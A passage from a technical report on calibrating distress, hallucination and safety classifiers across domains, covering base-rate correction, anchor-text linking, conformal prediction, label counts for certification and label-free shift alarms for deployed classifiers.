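If only the base rate differs between domains, a simpler correction is enough. Suppose a score of 0.74 correctly represents a 74% probability of distress in the hospital, where 10% of messages show distress, and the bank's rate is 1%. The hospital odds at that score are 0.74 / 0.26, or 2.85. Multiplying them by the ratio of the bank's base-rate odds to the hospital's, (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.091, gives odds of 0.26 and a probability of 21% at the bank. A reviewer there should expect about one in five flags at this score to be right.

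This correction is wrong if the classifier also responds differently to equally distressed people. The logistic curve would still give accurate probabilities, provided its shape is right and there are enough labels to fit it, but the number needed can be large. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examined the recalibration of language-model judges across eight domains. It derives a statistical bound that can prove a recalibration has failed, but not that it has worked. The bound is informative only with about 1,000 labels per domain, and the study had 40 items in each.

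Without labels, similar scores after recalibration don't establish that a threshold means the same thing across datasets. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a system that answers a question once its evidence score is high enough. The median score varied by 0.352 across six datasets, but by only 0.048 after the developers fitted a calibration on one dataset and applied it to all six. They take this as a sign that a threshold now has a more consistent meaning. That is plausible if the datasets are about equally easy to answer from the evidence. If they aren't, the medians should differ, and making them similar could hide a real difference.

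### Equal probabilities, different constructs

Suppose a distress classifier gives every message either a high or a low score. In the hospital, a high score mostly reflects hopelessness. In the bank, it reflects any mention of a missed payment. Experts label 1,000 messages from each:

| | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a high score | 200 | 100 |
| Distressed writers among them | 60 (30%) | 30 (30%) |
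| Messages with a low score | 800 | 900 |
| Distressed writers among them | 16 (2%) | 18 (2%) |
| Severely distressed writers with a high score | 36 of 38 (95%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Mildly distressed writers with a high score | 24 of 38 (63%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

Recalibration turns a high score into 0.30 and a low score into 0.02 in both domains. These probabilities are correct, and a reviewer can read them the same way in both. But the score rises with the severity of distress only in the hospital. At the bank it measures money trouble, so a severely distressed customer is no more likely to get a high score than a mildly distressed one.

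The difference matters when circumstances change. If the bank's payment system breaks down, 200 customers who are not distressed may write about missed payments. The bank then has 300 messages with a score of 0.30, which implies 90 distressed writers, but there are still only 30. The company could recalibrate again after the breakdown, but it would have to do so every time the link between missed payments and distress changed.

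Something similar happens with compliance detectors, which are supposed to apply a written rule to a case. New thresholds greatly improved their F1, but deleting the rule or replacing it with an unrelated one left their accuracy unchanged. This is expected for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which never receive the rule. But LPG-4B does receive it, and correctly identifies the relevant clause more than 90% of the time. Even so, replacing the violated rule with one that allowed the same conduct changed LPG-4B's verdict in only 7% of cases.

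The detectors seem to flag cases that sound like misconduct, regardless of the rule. The task is possible, since a general-purpose model that reasoned step by step got all four verdicts right on 74% of a sample of the templates on which LPG-4B almost always failed. A bank and a hospital with opposite rules on the same conduct could each recalibrate one of the weaker detectors and still be unable to measure compliance with their own rules.

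### Linking scores through anchor texts

Linking puts the scores from different domains on one scale. Suppose experts have prepared a mild and a severe set of anchor texts, each with a hospital version and a bank version that they judge equally severe. The hospital versions average 0.30 and 0.70, and the bank versions average 0.26 and 0.58. A straight line through these pairs gives

hospital equivalent = 1.25 × bank score − 0.025

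A bank score of 0.58 is then equivalent to a hospital score of 0.70. Unlike recalibration, this method keeps scores tied to severity and does not change them when the base rate changes.

The link corrects the zero point and the unit, but it cannot remove noise. If scores in both domains have noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, stretching the bank's scores by 1.25 raises their noise to 0.0625. With the numbers from the earlier straight-line example, a message at severity 5 would have about a 5% chance of being flagged in the bank and a 2% chance in the hospital. Before linking, the bank's chance was below 0.1%, so the link helps, but it doesn't make the two domains equivalent.

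Recalibration also cannot fix a classifier that measures money trouble at the bank. The cutoff would mean something only if severe bank texts scored higher than mild ones, and even then they might score higher because they mention more missed payments. If step 3 finds differences that are too large, Ikram and Haig will report each platform separately instead of linking them. If linking looks possible, they will repeat it with each anchor event left out in turn, to see whether the result depends on one of them. Their link is for averages and spreads on whole platforms. Using a link to decide about individual messages, as a company would, requires stronger evidence.

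### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a company wants to catch at least 95% of hallucinations and has 99 known examples. It sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest. A new hallucination is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so it has a 95% chance of scoring at or above the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the score is not a probability or is a poor measure of hallucination, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones.

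Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, applied this method to a score based on how far an answer departs from its source in meaning and wording. Each of four datasets had its own threshold, with a target of 95%:

| Dataset | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

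The method came close to its target on every dataset, but on HaluEval it flagged every faithful answer. The guarantee covers missed hallucinations but not false alarms. The threshold was 0.474 on Natural Questions, where the hallucinations were answers taken from other questions, and 0.060 on HaluEval, where they were more subtle. An answer that scored 0.2 would pass on Natural Questions and be flagged on HaluEval, though both thresholds have the same nominal guarantee.

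A different threshold would not have made the similarity score reliable. A language model acting as judge caught 67% of HaluEval's hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of faithful answers. The similarity score, with its threshold set to catch about the same share of hallucinations, wrongly flagged about 78% of faithful answers. These datasets differ more in how their hallucinations arose than in profession, so the results don't show how much the threshold would vary between medicine, finance and law.

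The guarantee can fail if the company moves a threshold to a new domain. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. The method produced a set of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated it on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 language models. Every model had pairs where the set contained the right answer well below 90% of the time, and for several models more than half the pairs were below 90%.

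The repair uses unlabelled questions from the new subject. A program learns to distinguish the old questions from the new ones, and old questions that look more like the new ones get more weight in the calibration. This raised coverage for every model but made the answer sets somewhat larger. The method works when similar texts have similar scores in both domains and only the mix of texts differs. If the classifier scores the same kind of text differently in the bank than in the hospital, reweighting hospital examples can't show how large the difference is.

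When the domains are pooled, the guarantee applies only to the average. Suppose 90% of a company's hallucinations come from the hospital and 10% from the bank. A threshold that catches 98% in the hospital and 68% in the bank meets a 95% target overall. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to the prompt, which keeps the average guarantee and makes coverage more even across prompts. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses cases where the mix of groups changes in unknown ways, and its method gave more stable results than the standard one in hallucination detection. A company that knows which domain each message comes from can calibrate each domain separately if it has enough labels.

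### How many labels a guarantee takes

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many labels such guarantees need. They studied systems that act only when their score is high enough and leave other cases to a person. A group of cases, such as one domain, receives a certificate if a test on labelled examples shows that at least 90% of the system's automatic decisions there are right. The table gives the number of labelled decisions needed in each group for an 80% chance of a certificate, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly certifying any group:

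| Groups certified together | True error rate | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

With one group and 179 labels, the system would pass with up to 11 errors. If the true error rate is 5%, each of three domains would need between 179 and 287 labels. The number of labels needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches the 10% limit, so a domain where the classifier barely meets that limit may never get a certificate in practice.

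The guarantee also assumes that the system's cases stay the same. Priye and colleagues tested two kinds of change in a system that sorts requests by purpose. In the first, requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the total, and precision fell to 75%. Reweighting the old examples by the known change in rates restored precision to 94%, but the system then handled only 46% of requests automatically. When they had to estimate the change, precision reached only 87%.

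In the second kind of change, the requests looked the same but some decisions that used to be right became wrong. Reweighting cannot help, because the texts contain no sign of the change. When 5% of the outcomes changed, fresh labels restored precision to 91%, with about half of requests handled automatically. When 10% changed, even fresh labels did not lead to a certificate. For a safety classifier, the first kind of change resembles a change in how common distress is, and the second resembles a change in what a score means.

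### What a monitor can notice without labels

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that needs no labels. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, a measure known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The alarm sounds when this gap exceeds a limit set on ordinary traffic. These are the average numbers of new messages before the alarm:

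| Classifier | Paraphrased prompts | Prompts in Singlish |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 |

The alarm went off sooner with Llama Guard 3 than with ShieldGemma when messages were paraphrased, but later when they were in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore that draws on several languages. The Singlish difference could be due to chance. How quickly a company notices a change therefore depends on its classifier as well as on the change. All the messages changed at once in these tests. In a simulation where only some changed, the alarm was reliable only if at least 20% did. A change at a bank that supplies 5% of a company's messages could easily go unnoticed unless the company monitors that bank separately.

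An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but not that the classifier has become less accurate. Most of Leong's new messages were harmful and the reference messages were harmless, so an accurate classifier should have scored them differently. Harmless variety can also set off the alarm. When Leong added creative writing, computer code and long conversations to the ordinary traffic, the false alarm rate rose from 4% to 23%. Resetting the limit on a representative mixture reduced it to 3%. An alarm tuned on hospital messages would probably sound at a bank even if the classifier worked equally well there.

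Leong also tried to repair the conformal threshold after an alarm, using a reweighting method similar to Lin and colleagues'. The method failed without warning for three of the four classifiers. The program that compared old and new texts separated them perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight, and the reweighting had almost no effect. Simplifying the numerical representation of the texts raised Llama Guard 3's coverage from 56% to 89% in one test, against a target of 90%. This result is hard to generalise because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful.

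### When to ask the experts again

| What the company wants to know | What it can check | Fresh expert labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Have the texts changed? | Length, vocabulary and subject in each domain | No |
| Have the scores changed? | Score distribution and flag rate in each domain | No |
| Has an update changed the classifier? | Scores on a fixed set of anchor texts | No, once experts have rated the set |
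| Are the flags reliable? | A random sample of flagged texts | Yes |
| How much does the classifier miss? | A sample that includes unflagged texts | Yes |
| Does a score still mean the same in each domain? | Scores of texts with equal severity ratings | Yes, from every domain |

The company can rescore the fixed anchor set after every update at almost no cost. Because the texts stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the classifier rather than from a change in the messages. But the set becomes outdated, since texts written before a new kind of loan or medical treatment appeared cannot show how the classifier handles messages about it.

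Suppose the bank's flag rate doubles while the anchor texts score as before. The classifier probably hasn't changed, but more customers may be in distress, or they may have started using words that the classifier mistakes for distress. If two classifiers disagree more than they used to, that is a reason to suspect the new wording, but they could also agree because both make the same mistake. To find out, experts have to rate the severity of a new sample of the bank's messages, including some that the classifier did not flag, and compare the classifier's scores for them with its scores for equally severe messages from before the change.
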